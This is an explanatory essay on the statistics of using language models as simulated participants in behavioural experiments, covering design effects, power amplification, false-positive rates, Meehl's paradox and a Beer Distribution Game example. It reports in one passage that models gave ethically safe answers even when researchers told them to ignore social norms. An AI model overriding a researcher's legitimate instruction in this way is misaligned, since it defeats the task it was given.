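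Fine-tuning on human data removed the typical exaggeration of effects but did not always make them accurate. Park and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the same questions and experiments. When the prompts contained surveys and interviews, the median ratio of the model's d to the human d was 1.0. But the ratios for individual experiments ranged from 0.0 to 2.0, and the model predicted no difference between conditions in the fairness experiment. When the prompts contained only demographic details, the median ratio was 0.0, because training had erased three of the four clear effects. Since the training data included human results from these experiments, the ratio of 1.0 is weak evidence of how well the model would predict new ones.

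### What counts as an observation

The formula for t assumes n independent observations. If a researcher sends the same prompt to a model 1,000 times, each time in a fresh session, the replies are independent in a limited sense. Lin describes them as conditionally independent draws, meaning that for a given model and prompt, one reply doesn't influence the next. Like more rolls of a single die, more replies give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to that prompt, but they don't provide information about other models or prompts.

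Treating 1,000 such replies as if they came from 1,000 people is pseudo-replication. Lin compares it to an experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations from one participant. With language models, the independent unit may be a model, a prompt or a session, depending on what the researcher varied.

Park and colleagues ran their interview-based simulations of 200 people twice. The two runs agreed on about 95% of the General Social Survey questions and nearly 90% of choices in economic games, whereas the people themselves repeated their game choices only 53% of the time. Running each simulated person ten times would therefore produce ten times as many rows of data but hardly any new information about how people differ.

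Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 runs in 5 clusters of 200, where each cluster is a different model or a different wording of the prompt. Let m be the number of runs per cluster and ρ the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Compared with independent observations, the variance of the overall average is larger by this factor:

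design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information as about 25 independent observations (1,000 / 40.8). A standard error calculated without accounting for the clusters is too small by a factor of √40.8, or about 6.4. Lin cites evidence that uncorrected standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more, which corresponds to a design effect of at least 9.

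Adding more runs to the same five clusters provides little extra information. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 5 / 0.2 = 25, so even a million runs would be equivalent to no more than 25 independent observations. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 50 wordings, with 20 runs each, lowers the design effect to 4.8 and makes them equivalent to about 208 independent observations.

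These figures are for a single average, or for a comparison in which each cluster belongs to only one condition. Researchers usually run every wording in both conditions, and then a wording that raises all the responses equally cancels out of the treatment effect. The remaining problem is that the treatment effect itself may differ between wordings. If its standard deviation across J wordings is τ, and each wording has m runs per condition, the variance of the estimated treatment effect is:

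τ²/J + 2s²/(Jm)

Suppose an experiment has 5 wordings with 100 runs per condition each, a spread of 4, an average effect of 2, and a τ of 2. The second term is only 0.064, so ignoring the wordings would give a standard error of 0.25 and a t of 7.9. The first term is 0.8, which makes the correct standard error 0.93 and t 2.2. With only five wordings, t has to exceed 2.78 to be significant, so the result is not significant. The first term doesn't depend on m, and only more wordings can reduce it.

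Repeated decisions in one session are also statistically dependent. For the widget task, the simplest correction is to average each simulated participant's 25 orders, as researchers do with people. Lin likewise recommends averaging within clusters of runs when only the cluster average matters, and using multilevel models when researchers are interested in the variation within clusters. The usual corrections become unreliable with fewer than about 20 clusters, and Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models only as descriptions of those models.

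The most common design, one model with one prompt, is also the hardest to correct. It has a single cluster, so the data contain no information about ρ or τ, and statistical software will report a tiny standard error without any warning. That standard error is right for a claim about how this model responds to this prompt, because 1,000 runs are then 1,000 observations. It is not right for claims about language models in general or about people, which need samples of models and of people respectively.

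Because each run costs little, researchers can also easily repeat the whole test. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher tries 20 independent set-ups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Lin therefore recommends that researchers name one or a few main comparisons in advance, correct for the number of comparisons, and report every prompt they tried, including those they abandoned.

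### The power-amplification argument

Many human studies are too small to detect the effects they are looking for, and simulated participants cost almost nothing. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, concludes that language models can "amplify" statistical power. The argument rests on a theorem about a test with N observations, a true effect of Δ and a known standard deviation of σ:

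power = Φ(√N × Δ/σ − 1.96)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets. Power increases with N. In Yang's example, Δ/σ is 0.2, and a human study with 100 observations has a power of 51.6%. With 1,000 simulated observations, the power is above 99.9%. The formula is for a single average. For a comparison of two conditions, the power would be 29% with 100 participants in each condition and 99% with 1,000.

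The theorem is correct, but it assumes that Δ is the same in both studies. In the simulated study, Δ is the difference between the model's averages in the two conditions. More runs make that difference easier to detect, but detecting it does not establish that people show it too.

Yang addresses this question with other theorems, which show that a model's estimates approach the human averages as n, the number of human observations it was trained on, grows. The theorems assume that these observations are a representative sample of the target population and include every experimental condition. Power amplification instead increases the number of replies generated after training, and another 10,000 replies would give the model no new information about people.

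One of Yang's own results limits the argument further. If the model cannot represent the human responses exactly, its average for a condition differs from the human average by some bias ε. As the training data grow, the expected squared error approaches ε² rather than zero, and Yang describes this as a permanent floor.

The earlier example shows what happens to the test. Suppose the human effect is 2, and the model's effect is 3 with a spread of 4. If each simulated study happens to estimate the model's effect exactly, the results are:

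| Runs per condition | Standard error | t | 95% interval | Contains the human effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 3.75 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 2.5 to 3.5 | No |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 37.5 | 2.8 to 3.2 | No |

The largest study has the highest t, but its interval is also the most misleading. The interval stops containing the human effect once its half-width, 1.96 × 4 × √(2/n), falls below the bias of 1, at about 123 runs per condition. A human study with 5,000 people per condition and a spread of 10 would typically give an interval of about 1.6 to 2.4, centred on the human effect.

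*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a yes-or-no survey question. In its illustration, 6 or fewer simulated answers make the interval too wide to be useful, while 18 or more make it too narrow to contain the human average. The paper chooses the number of simulated answers so that the interval contains the human average at its stated rate. The interval's width then shows how far the model is from people.

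A biased simulation can still be more accurate than a small human study. In the example, a human study with 50 people per condition has a standard error of 2, so its estimate is typically further from the truth than that of a simulation with a bias of 1. With unlimited runs, the simulation would have the same average squared error as a human study with 200 people per condition. This is the best case for amplification, but it requires knowing that the bias is about 1, which can't be learned from the simulated data.

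Yang's calibration procedure is meant to supply this information. The researcher compares at least 500 simulated responses with matching human ones, and abandons the simulation if the estimated bias is as large as the effect of interest. In Yang's first example, the human study the simulation would replace needs only 200 people.

The stopping rule also uses the bias averaged over conditions, so it would miss errors that cancel out because they run in opposite directions in the two conditions, like the quarter-widget errors discussed earlier. Yang does recommend checking the bias in each condition as well, and the difference between those biases is what matters for a treatment effect.

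The procedure isn't intended for testing theories of behaviour. Yang excludes research on why people behave as they do, arguing that a model of average responses doesn't reproduce the mechanisms that produce those responses. This would rule out a test of prospective accounting. Yang also excludes new kinds of experiment that have no counterpart in the training data.

### When less noise is an advantage

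Researchers reduce noise in experiments with people by using standard instructions, checking comprehension and repeating the task, and nobody thinks less of a result because these measures made it significant. For example, averaging each student's 25 widget orders leaves the expected treatment effect unchanged. It increases t by a factor of about 1.75, given the spreads assumed earlier (about 2.4 widgets for single orders and 1.36 for averages).

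Simulated participants also read every instruction and don't get tired or distracted by other people in the room. A reader could reasonably ask why the smaller spread in their responses should not count as better experimental control.

Unlike a simulation, a controlled laboratory still contains people, so whatever produces the treatment effect outside the laboratory can also produce it inside. A simulation replaces that process with another one. The analogy therefore holds only if the treatment effect, in the outcome's own units, is the same for the model as for people. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the model's effect was usually much larger. Less noise alone would have reduced the standard errors but left the effects roughly the same size as in people.

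The missing variation must also be irrelevant to the theory. Averaging over rounds removes fluctuations that play no part in prospective accounting. But if a theory explains an average effect by people's errors, as the error account of newsvendor orders does, a participant who makes fewer errors should show a smaller effect. Differences between people can also matter. Suppose a policy raises orders by 4 units for half of the population and has no effect on the rest. A model that raised every order by 2 would match the average effect and produce a more significant result, but it would not match the effect on any individual.

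Finally, reducing noise doesn't change what counts as a participant. Halving the noise in a study of 50 people gives more precise data on 50 people, whereas the same reduction across 50 runs of one model gives more precise data on only that model. Averaging the runs doesn't remove the errors they share, while averaging across different people partly cancels their independent errors.

Low noise is most useful when the claim is about the model itself, or when the simulation is a first step towards a human experiment. A firm that plans to let an AI agent place its orders can use a few dozen runs to measure precisely how that agent responds to payment terms. Researchers screening designs for a human experiment can likewise learn with few runs which ones change the model's responses at all.

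For a claim about people, a researcher can check how much a significant result depends on the small spread by recalculating t with the human spread, taken from the benchmark or a similar experiment, while keeping the simulated effect and sample size. In the example with an effect of 3, a spread of 4 and 50 runs per condition, using the human spread of 10 reduces t from 3.75 to 3/10 × 5 = 1.5. A human study of that size would therefore probably have given a null result even if people showed the same effect as the model. With an effect of 5, t would be 2.5 at the human spread, so the result would be significant even without the small spread, but the researcher would still have to find out whether people show an effect that large.

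## Testing for effects that people do not show

A significant result supports an effect only if the same procedure would usually give a null result when there is no effect. In an experiment with people, random assignment and the 5% threshold limit false positives to about one in 20 tests of effects that don't exist. The threshold gives less protection against them in a simulation because it only accounts for random variation between a model's replies. If a model reacts to a detail that people would ignore, that reaction will be significant every time, given enough runs.

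The value of a significant simulated result depends on s, the share of real human effects for which the simulation gives a significant result, and f, the share of absent effects for which it also gives one. If half of the hypotheses tested are true, a significant result raises the probability that a hypothesis is true from 50% to s/(s + f). With s at 80% and f at 5%, that probability is 94%. If f is 75% instead, it is 52%, and the researcher has learned almost nothing. Validation studies that include only established effects measure s but not f.

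### A replication of 156 experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, measured both rates. They repeated 156 psychology and management experiments in which participants read about an invented situation and respond to it. The simulated participants were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the experiments came from five leading journals and included nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 of interactions.

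| Outcome | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 73–81% |
| Interaction effects reproduced | 46–63% |
| Simulated effect size compared with the human one | About 2–3 times as large |
| Significant results where the human study found none | 68–83% |

The effect sizes are on the Fisher z scale, a transformation of the correlation r that is almost equal to r when r is small. Researchers who used the simulated effects to set the sample size of a human study would recruit far too few people.

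The models reproduced far fewer findings about race, gender and ethics. Tsinghua University reports that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. So they also missed some effects that people do show.

The first and last figures matter most because they overlap, which means the models gave significant results about as often when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one. The two rates aren't exactly comparable, since the first includes only effects in the same direction as the human one and the last includes any significant effect. If half of the effects in the last row pointed against the original hypothesis, and a researcher accepted only those that agreed with it, f would be about 38%. A significant result would then raise the probability that the hypothesis is true from 50% to 67%.

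### Cleaner data or effects that exist only in the model

Cui and colleagues give two possible explanations for effects that appeared in the simulated data but not in the human studies. The effects may be real but hidden by noise in the human studies, since the simulated data had narrower confidence intervals. Alternatively, the models may exaggerate effects. Li Ning, who led the team, favours the first explanation in the university's article, saying that people are distracted by many thoughts while repeated calls to a model reach essentially the same respondent.

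Low variability alone can't create a difference between conditions. If a model's average response were the same in both conditions, about 5% of tests would be significant however little the responses varied. A rate of 68% to 83% therefore means that the models' averages differed in most of these experiments. It remains uncertain whether people's averages also differ, and in the same direction.

Some effects that appear in simulations but not in human studies may be real, because many human studies are too small to detect them reliably. But if most of these simulated effects are real, a very large share of the original hypotheses must have been true. Suppose the human studies had 50% power and the simulations detected only real effects. For 75% of the human null results to be missed real effects, about 85% of all the hypotheses tested would have to be true, or 93% if the human studies had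 80% power. Shares this high are believable only if "true" includes differences too small to matter.

The effect sizes also count against the first reading, that the models simply remove noise from human behaviour. If that were all they did, their effects should rank the experiments much as the human effects do. Hullman and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.5 between the two sets of effect sizes. Sampling error in the human studies would lower the correlation somewhat, but some of the disagreement probably comes from the models. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, most of the inflation in effect sizes came from differences between conditions that were too large in the outcome's own units.

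Existing data could help to separate the two readings, because a null result still has a direction. If the hidden effects in people were large enough to give an expected t of 1, about 81% of the null results would be in the direction of the real effect. If the simulated effects existed only in the model, the human results would match their direction about half the time. Among 40 null findings, that means roughly 32 agreements under the first reading and 20 under the second. Tsinghua's article reports about 80% agreement on direction even where a result did not fully replicate, but it gives no separate figure for null findings.

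Researchers' choices may have pushed the original estimates towards the hypothesis, and a model trained on psychology papers may be biased in the same direction, which would weaken the sign test. Larger human studies would be more conclusive. If a simulated effect is 3 units and people's responses have a standard deviation of 10, a study with 500 people per condition estimates the human effect to within about 1.2 units, precisely enough to distinguish an effect of 3 from one of 0.

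### Findings that failed to replicate with people

Many Labs 2, which tried to replicate 28 psychological findings, provides some human null results of this quality. One of its experiments had 7,228 participants, enough to estimate Cohen's d to within about 0.05.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, simulated 14 of the 28 studies. Nine of these had replicated with people and five had not. They ran GPT-4o and three small open models at several temperatures, with 1,000 responses for each set-up. They counted a finding as confirmed if the simulated effect was significant and in the original direction. They conclude that models rarely confirm the findings that failed with people. This looks much better than Cui and colleagues' result.

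The counts behind this conclusion are less reassuring. The published rates imply that Llama at temperature 0.1 confirmed none of four unreplicated findings, but only one of eight replicated ones. Some of its replies probably did not vary at all, which makes a test impossible, and the researchers counted such cases as failures to replicate. Under that rule, a program that always gave the same answer would also confirm none of the unreplicated findings. GPT-4o at temperature 1 confirmed three of four unreplicated findings and only two of six replicated ones. Mistral did best at the same temperature, confirming one of four unreplicated findings and five of seven replicated ones.

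Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, report pilot results for the same project and plan to add the operations experiments that Zhang and colleagues simulated. They checked whether simulations agreed with the human replications on significance and direction. When they gave the simulated participants different personas, the responses had 2.4 times the variance, and agreement rose from 7.7% to 37.5% of studies. With personas, the simulations agreed with 55.6% of the successful human replications and 14.3% of the failed ones, which fits five of nine successful replications and one of seven failed ones. In most of the other six failed replications, the simulation presumably showed a significant effect that people did not.

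Both sets of results could be right, because the teams differ in how they score a simulation that gives a significant effect in the opposite direction to the original. Saynova and colleagues count it as correctly rejecting the finding, while Wong and Maier would count it as disagreeing with a human null result. Many false effects may therefore run opposite to the original findings, which would fit the reading that they exist only in the model. The two teams also used different models and prompts, and neither had more than seven failed replications.

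Other recent evaluations contain even less information about false effects. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested ten models with four kinds of prompt on 12 classic studies. For each test, they estimated the probability that the effect is positive, negative or null, once from the human data (h) and once from the simulated data (a). The agreement score is:

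h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

The average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 out of 1. The formula can give a high score for a correct null result, but Liu and colleagues scored only hypotheses that later human research supports. If the human evidence makes a positive effect 95% likely, a simulation that always gives overwhelming evidence for the expected effect scores 0.95. The benchmark would penalise that behaviour only if it included hypotheses that failed when tested on people.

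*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes positive, negative and null results. GPT-4o's results had the same classification as people's in all three foreign-policy experiments with individuals, and the same direction in five of six comparisons with groups. The paper reports shared null results separately, which is sensible because two imprecise studies can both miss a real effect.

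### How changing one detail changes others

A prompt can create an effect because it describes only part of a situation. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrate this with grocery prices. They set the price of each of 40 products at 11 levels, from zero to twice the regular price. They gave GPT-4o mini one price at a time and asked whether it would buy the product, repeating the question 50 times at each price.

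About 1,000 Americans answered the same kind of question, and they bought less as prices rose. The simulated demand curve was shaped like an upside-down U, so purchases rose with price over part of the range. The shape remained when the researchers left out the price of zero, which might have been unusual enough to affect the model's answers.

To find out why, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left open. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. These things often go together in ordinary shops, but an experiment is supposed to change only the price.

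Suppose that the probability of buying a product at price p, when a competing product costs c, is 0.5 − 0.1(p − c). The competitor costs $5. Raising p from $5 to $7 lowers the probability from 50% to 30%. If the model's assumed competing price rises by 80 cents for every dollar added to p, c becomes $6.60 and the probability falls only to 46%. If it rises by $1.20 for every dollar, the probability increases to 54%. In general:

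simulated effect = β + γδ

Here β is the effect of the treatment when the background stays fixed, δ is the change in the assumed background, and γ is the effect of the background on the response. Even if β is zero, the simulated effect is γδ.

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It balances people's backgrounds because those exist before the experiment begins, but a simulated participant's background takes shape only after the model has read the treatment.

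Adding missing information to the prompt helps only to a limited extent. Demographic details improved the demand curves but did not fully correct them. When Gui and Toubia stated the competitor's price in a Coca-Cola example, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than the competitor and did not when it cost more, because the comparison now dominated the decision. In another test, as they increased the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30, the prediction error fell and then rose.

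They recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. One prompt included the fact that the price was random, its range, and the fact that the customer would see only one price. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the purchase probability fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. The prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of revealing the design.

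The widget prompt leaves fewer details open than a grocery prompt because it specifies the cost, the price and the dice, but it doesn't specify the business owner's wealth or attitude to risk. A model might associate a business whose customers pay in advance with a different kind of owner than a business that pays its own costs, and order differently for that reason.

### When the prompt reveals the hypothesis

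Telling a model about the design also risks leading it to produce the result the experiment is famous for. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants judge which of several lines matches another in length after hearing other people unanimously give a wrong answer. Bose takes 37% as the rate at which people go along with the group.

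When the prompt presented the task as routine, none of the three models conformed on the original line task. When the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment, the conformity rate of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0% to 83.3%. The two Llama models still conformed less than 1% of the time. Many of gpt-oss-120B's conforming replies stated the correct answer and then followed the group. The model may have recognised the experiment or treated the word "conformity" as an instruction.

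Bose also ran a version that replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed 39.2% of the time, but the effect disappeared when the prompt did not name it. A researcher who had tried only the prompt that named the experiment would have reported an almost perfect match with people.

Gui and Toubia's advice is compatible with this finding if researchers reveal only how they assigned the treatment. For example, a prompt can state that prices are random without stating what effect high prices are expected to have. Researchers can check whether a model still guesses the hypothesis by asking it, in a separate session, what the experiment is about.

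### The choice among many set-ups

Researchers can also produce a false effect by trying several prompts and keeping one that shows the effect. To measure how much such choices can change the results, Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details and the way the prompt grouped the questions. One outcome, the correlation between belief in a just world and a preference between Black and white Americans, was 0.26 among the people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations.

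With 85 participants, a correlation is significant if it is above about 0.21 or below about −0.21. Depending on the set-up, a researcher could have reported a significant positive relationship, a significant negative one or none. The most accurate set-up, GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, gave a correlation of 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

Some of the disagreement with the human figure comes from the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a simulation differed from one half. The small sample can't explain why simulations of the same people differ so much from one another. Random token sampling doesn't explain it either, because the 31 usable set-ups at temperature 0 covered the full range.

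The usual correction for multiple tests offers little protection because it guards against results that are significant by chance, and a model may respond to one particular wording the same way every time. Changes to the experimental materials can also affect the results. Cui and colleagues added explanations when a model handled a concept poorly or repeated the same answer, which may have made the simulations more realistic but may also have made the treatments more obvious.

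The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label from an AI system and others without. The label had a significant effect on people and on all three models. After allowing for political affiliation, it explained 0.3% of the variance in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in Gemma's and 16.8% in those of Llama 3.2, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. Cohen's d was roughly 0.9 for Llama and 0.1 for people.

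All three models would pass a test of direction and significance. But people showed an effect for every hypothesis in this experiment, so it can't measure how often the models would show an effect that people don't.

### Meehl's paradox

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, pointed out that better experiments make it easier to confirm a theory that predicts only the direction of an effect, whether or not the theory is true.

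The argument starts from the claim that two groups almost never have exactly the same average. In a sample of more than 55,000 Minnesota school students, Meehl and a colleague found significant relationships in 91% of the pairs drawn from 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order and an interest in woodworking. Meehl accepted that the claim is less certain for randomised experiments, but argued that almost any noticeable treatment slightly affects attention, arousal or motivation.

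Suppose a researcher draws a psychological theory at random from one urn and an experiment from another, then uses the theory to predict which condition will have the higher average. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment, so the prediction is right half the time. A small study will often miss the difference, but as precision improves, the chance of a significant result in the predicted direction approaches 50%.

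The table gives the chance that a worthless theory passes a 5% test when the real difference is 1 unit in a random direction. The standard deviations are those from the earlier examples, 10 for people and 4 for simulated participants.

| Participants per condition | Standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12% |
| 500 | 18% | 49% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50% |

Tests on simulated participants reach the 50% limit much sooner, because the responses vary less and researchers can easily run thousands of participants. A significant result is then weak evidence for the theory. Suppose a correct theory implies an effect of 5 units. In a human study with 50 people per condition, the theory would pass about 71% of the time, 18 times as often as a worthless one. With 5,000 people per condition, it would always pass, but only twice as often as a worthless one.

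The larger study is still better, because it measures the effect precisely enough to distinguish 5 units from 1. A researcher who reports only that the effect was significant and in the predicted direction leaves that information out.

In a simulation, a false theory may have more than a 50% chance of predicting the direction of the result. In Meehl's urn example, a worthless theory has no connection with the result, but a language model has learned from texts that describe popular theories and their predictions. If this led the model to produce the predicted direction 80% of the time for false theories, even a correct theory that always passed would pass only 1.25 times as often as a false one. Bose's experiment shows that a description of the study can influence at least one model in this way.

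Physics avoids the paradox because its theories usually predict a number. More precise measurement narrows the range of results that fit the prediction, so a false theory is more likely to fail. Meehl (1990) notes that a significant difference counts against a theory that predicts a value but in favour of one that predicts only a direction.

### Checks that a researcher can run

The simplest check is a negative control, a treatment that should have no effect. In the widget task, a researcher could change the poker chips from red to blue, or swap two unrelated sentences. Meehl names a slight change of word order as one of the few manipulations that might truly have no effect on people. If a researcher tests 20 such changes, about one should be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. If ten are, a p-value below 0.05 means very little for that model and prompt.

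The controls also help in judging the size of the treatment effect. If the payment scheme were another irrelevant change, its effect would be larger than those of all 20 controls only one time in 21 (4.8%). This comparison is fair only if the controls alter the prompt about as much as the treatment does, so replacing one colour with another is a weak control for a treatment that rewrites a whole paragraph.

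Rewording the real conditions tests whether an effect depends on the situation or on a particular phrase. Bose's design is a good example because it runs each task with and without the experiment's name, and in both a familiar and an invented version. The opposite check is to make a small change in wording that greatly changes the meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) made such changes to moral scenarios. According to Cummins's summary, people changed their ratings, while the models' ratings stayed nearly the same. The same discrepancy appeared with Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

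Testing several models is useful mainly when they disagree, as they did about the credibility labels. Agreement is weaker evidence because models learn from similar texts and can share errors. All three models that Cui and colleagues tested produced significant results for at least 68% of the null findings, so requiring a majority to agree would still have left many false positives.

Estimating the false-alarm rate directly requires a fair number of experiments in which large human samples showed no effect. If a simulation correctly gives a null result in each of five such experiments, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 20 experiments, the upper limit falls to 14%. The set should also include experiments with real effects, because otherwise a model that never responds to anything would get a perfect score. One candidate from operations management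 is the contract-framing experiment, which showed no significant effect in the large Dallas sample but a significant effect in several models.

The best answer to Meehl's paradox is to predict the size of an effect, or a range for it. Prospective accounting can supply such a prediction for the widget task. If people count 70% of an up-front payment, whether they make it or receive it, they should order about 11.6 widgets under own financing and 9.4 under customer financing, a treatment effect of 2.3 widgets. Weights between 60% and 80% give a range of about 1.5 to 3.1 widgets.

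When LLaMA-70B explained its reasoning before each order, the effect was 0.45 widgets. With enough runs, an effect of that size would be significant and confirm the directional hypothesis, but it would also fall more clearly outside the predicted range. The range is also a harder test of the theory. The two Michigan runs with people gave effects of 0.9 and 1.1 widgets, which support the predicted direction but suggest that those participants gave up-front payments a weight above 80%.

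## A worked example: information sharing in the Beer Distribution Game

A recent simulation of the Beer Distribution Game is a good test case for all of these checks. The researchers suggest that simulated participants could help test theories when human data are inconclusive. They and the researchers who ran the game with people published enough figures for readers to redo the main comparisons.

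### The game and the bullwhip effect

Management teachers have used the game since the 1960s. Four players run a supply chain for beer: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer. Each week, every player receives a delivery, ships as much as possible of what the next stage down has ordered, and decides how many cases to order from the next stage up. The manufacturer instead decides how many to produce. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes at least another two weeks to arrive. Production takes three weeks. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case still owed to a customer costs $1.

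Researchers measure how much a player's orders change from week to week by calculating their variance, called "order variance". Order variance usually rises with each stage further from the customer, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. This costs firms money through excess stock, shortages and unnecessary capacity.

Part of the bullwhip effect has rational causes, such as ordering in large batches or stocking up while prices are low. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed these causes to see how much of the effect would remain. Prices never changed, production capacity was unlimited, and all players knew that customers were equally likely to want any whole number of cases from 0 to 8. Under these conditions, the best policy is to bring stock to the right level and then pass on each order unchanged, so orders should vary equally at all four stages.

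People did not play this way, and order variance rose at 27 of the 33 links between neighbouring stages. Croson and Donohue attribute this partly to players underweighting the "supply line", the beer they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a player wants 12 cases in stock, has 8 and orders 4 extra. The extra cases take at least four weeks to arrive, so the next week the player still sees a gap of 4 and orders another 4. After four weeks the player has ordered 16 extra cases to fill a gap of 4 and must then cut orders sharply. The supplier sees this swing and may overreact in the same way.

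Croson and Donohue measured the mistake by running a separate regression for each of 44 players. On average, one more case in stock lowered a player's next order by 0.24 cases, while one more case on order lowered it by only 0.03. Both figures would be 1 under the best policy. All 44 players gave cases on order less weight than cases in stock, as did 15 of 16 logistics professionals in an informal session.

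Croson and Donohue then tested a possible remedy. They hypothesised that order variance would fall if all four players could see one another's inventories. A wholesaler's large order is less alarming to a distributor who can see that the wholesaler has run out of beer.

### The human results

Eleven teams of students played in each condition for 48 simulated weeks, without knowing how long the game would last. Every team faced the same sequence of customer demand. Students received $5 plus a bonus that ranged from $20 for the team with the lowest total cost to nothing for the team with the highest. The instructions and payment were the same in both conditions. The sharing condition added only a bar chart of the four inventories, which the software updated every week. However, each condition used a different class of students, so the researchers did not randomly assign individuals to conditions.

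| Stage | Average order variance, no sharing | Average order variance, sharing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.73 | 10.13 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.56 | 16.98 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.83 | 23.18 | 52% |
| Manufacturer | 57.95 | 36.37 | 37% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from distributors and manufacturers, the two stages furthest from the customer. (The figure for distributors without sharing would be about 39 rather than 47.83, and their reduction 41%, if calculated from the ratios in the article's text.) With sharing, 42 of 44 players still underweighted the supply line, so it did not correct the underlying mistake. Croson and Donohue conclude that the chart helped distributors and manufacturers anticipate the orders they would receive.

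The researchers compared the conditions, each with 44 players, using a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all players by order variance and checks whether those in one condition tend to rank higher. The article reports z = 1.92 and a two-tailed p-value of 0.028, but that is the one-tailed value. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value when the result points that way. The two-tailed value is 0.056, as Katok and Hyndman report in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, so the original result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold.

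Two later samples, of 260 students at Dallas and 224 at Wisconsin, were much larger than the original. The p-values were 0.221 and 0.048 respectively, so Katok and Hyndman call the outcome a partial replication. Unlike the original, both samples contained extreme outliers. Without sharing, the average order variance at Dallas was 8,434, but the median was only 20. A single very large order can have this effect, since a player who orders 4 cases a week for 47 weeks and 700 in one week has an order variance of about 10,000.

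Because of outliers at Wisconsin, the average order variance rose from 1,148 to 4,647 with sharing, even though the median fell from 31 to 20. The Mann–Whitney test is much less sensitive to outliers because it uses only the ranks. Katok and Hyndman also reached the same conclusions after removing outliers in several ways.

In *Response to Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, Croson and Donohue suggest reasons for the differences. Some Dallas students played from home and may have been less sure that their teammates understood the game. Larger samples are also more likely to include people with unusual strategies, and students now know more about the bullwhip effect than they did 20 years ago.

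The difference between the two sites may not need an explanation, though. A Mann–Whitney result can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen player without sharing has a higher order variance than a randomly chosen player with it:

chance = 0.5 + z × √((n + m + 1) / (12nm))

Here n and m are the numbers of players in the two conditions. If sharing has no effect, the chance is 50%. The chance recalculated from the published p-values was 62% in the original study, 54% at Dallas and 58% at Wisconsin. The gap between the two later sites is about 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so sampling error alone could easily produce it.

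The human evidence is also considerably stronger when combined than the individual p-values suggest. Weighting the two replications by their precision gives a chance of 56%, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.025. Adding the original study gives 57% and a p-value of about 0.005. These recalculations treat players on the same team as independent, as the published tests do, so they probably overstate the evidence somewhat, but all three samples show an effect in the same direction.

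### The simulated result

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, replaced all four players with language models. They tested four teams, each made up of copies of a single model. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 represented shallow reasoners, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 represented deep ones. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026. Each team played 32 games of 20 weeks in each condition. The researchers also built mixed teams of one deep reasoner and three shallow ones.

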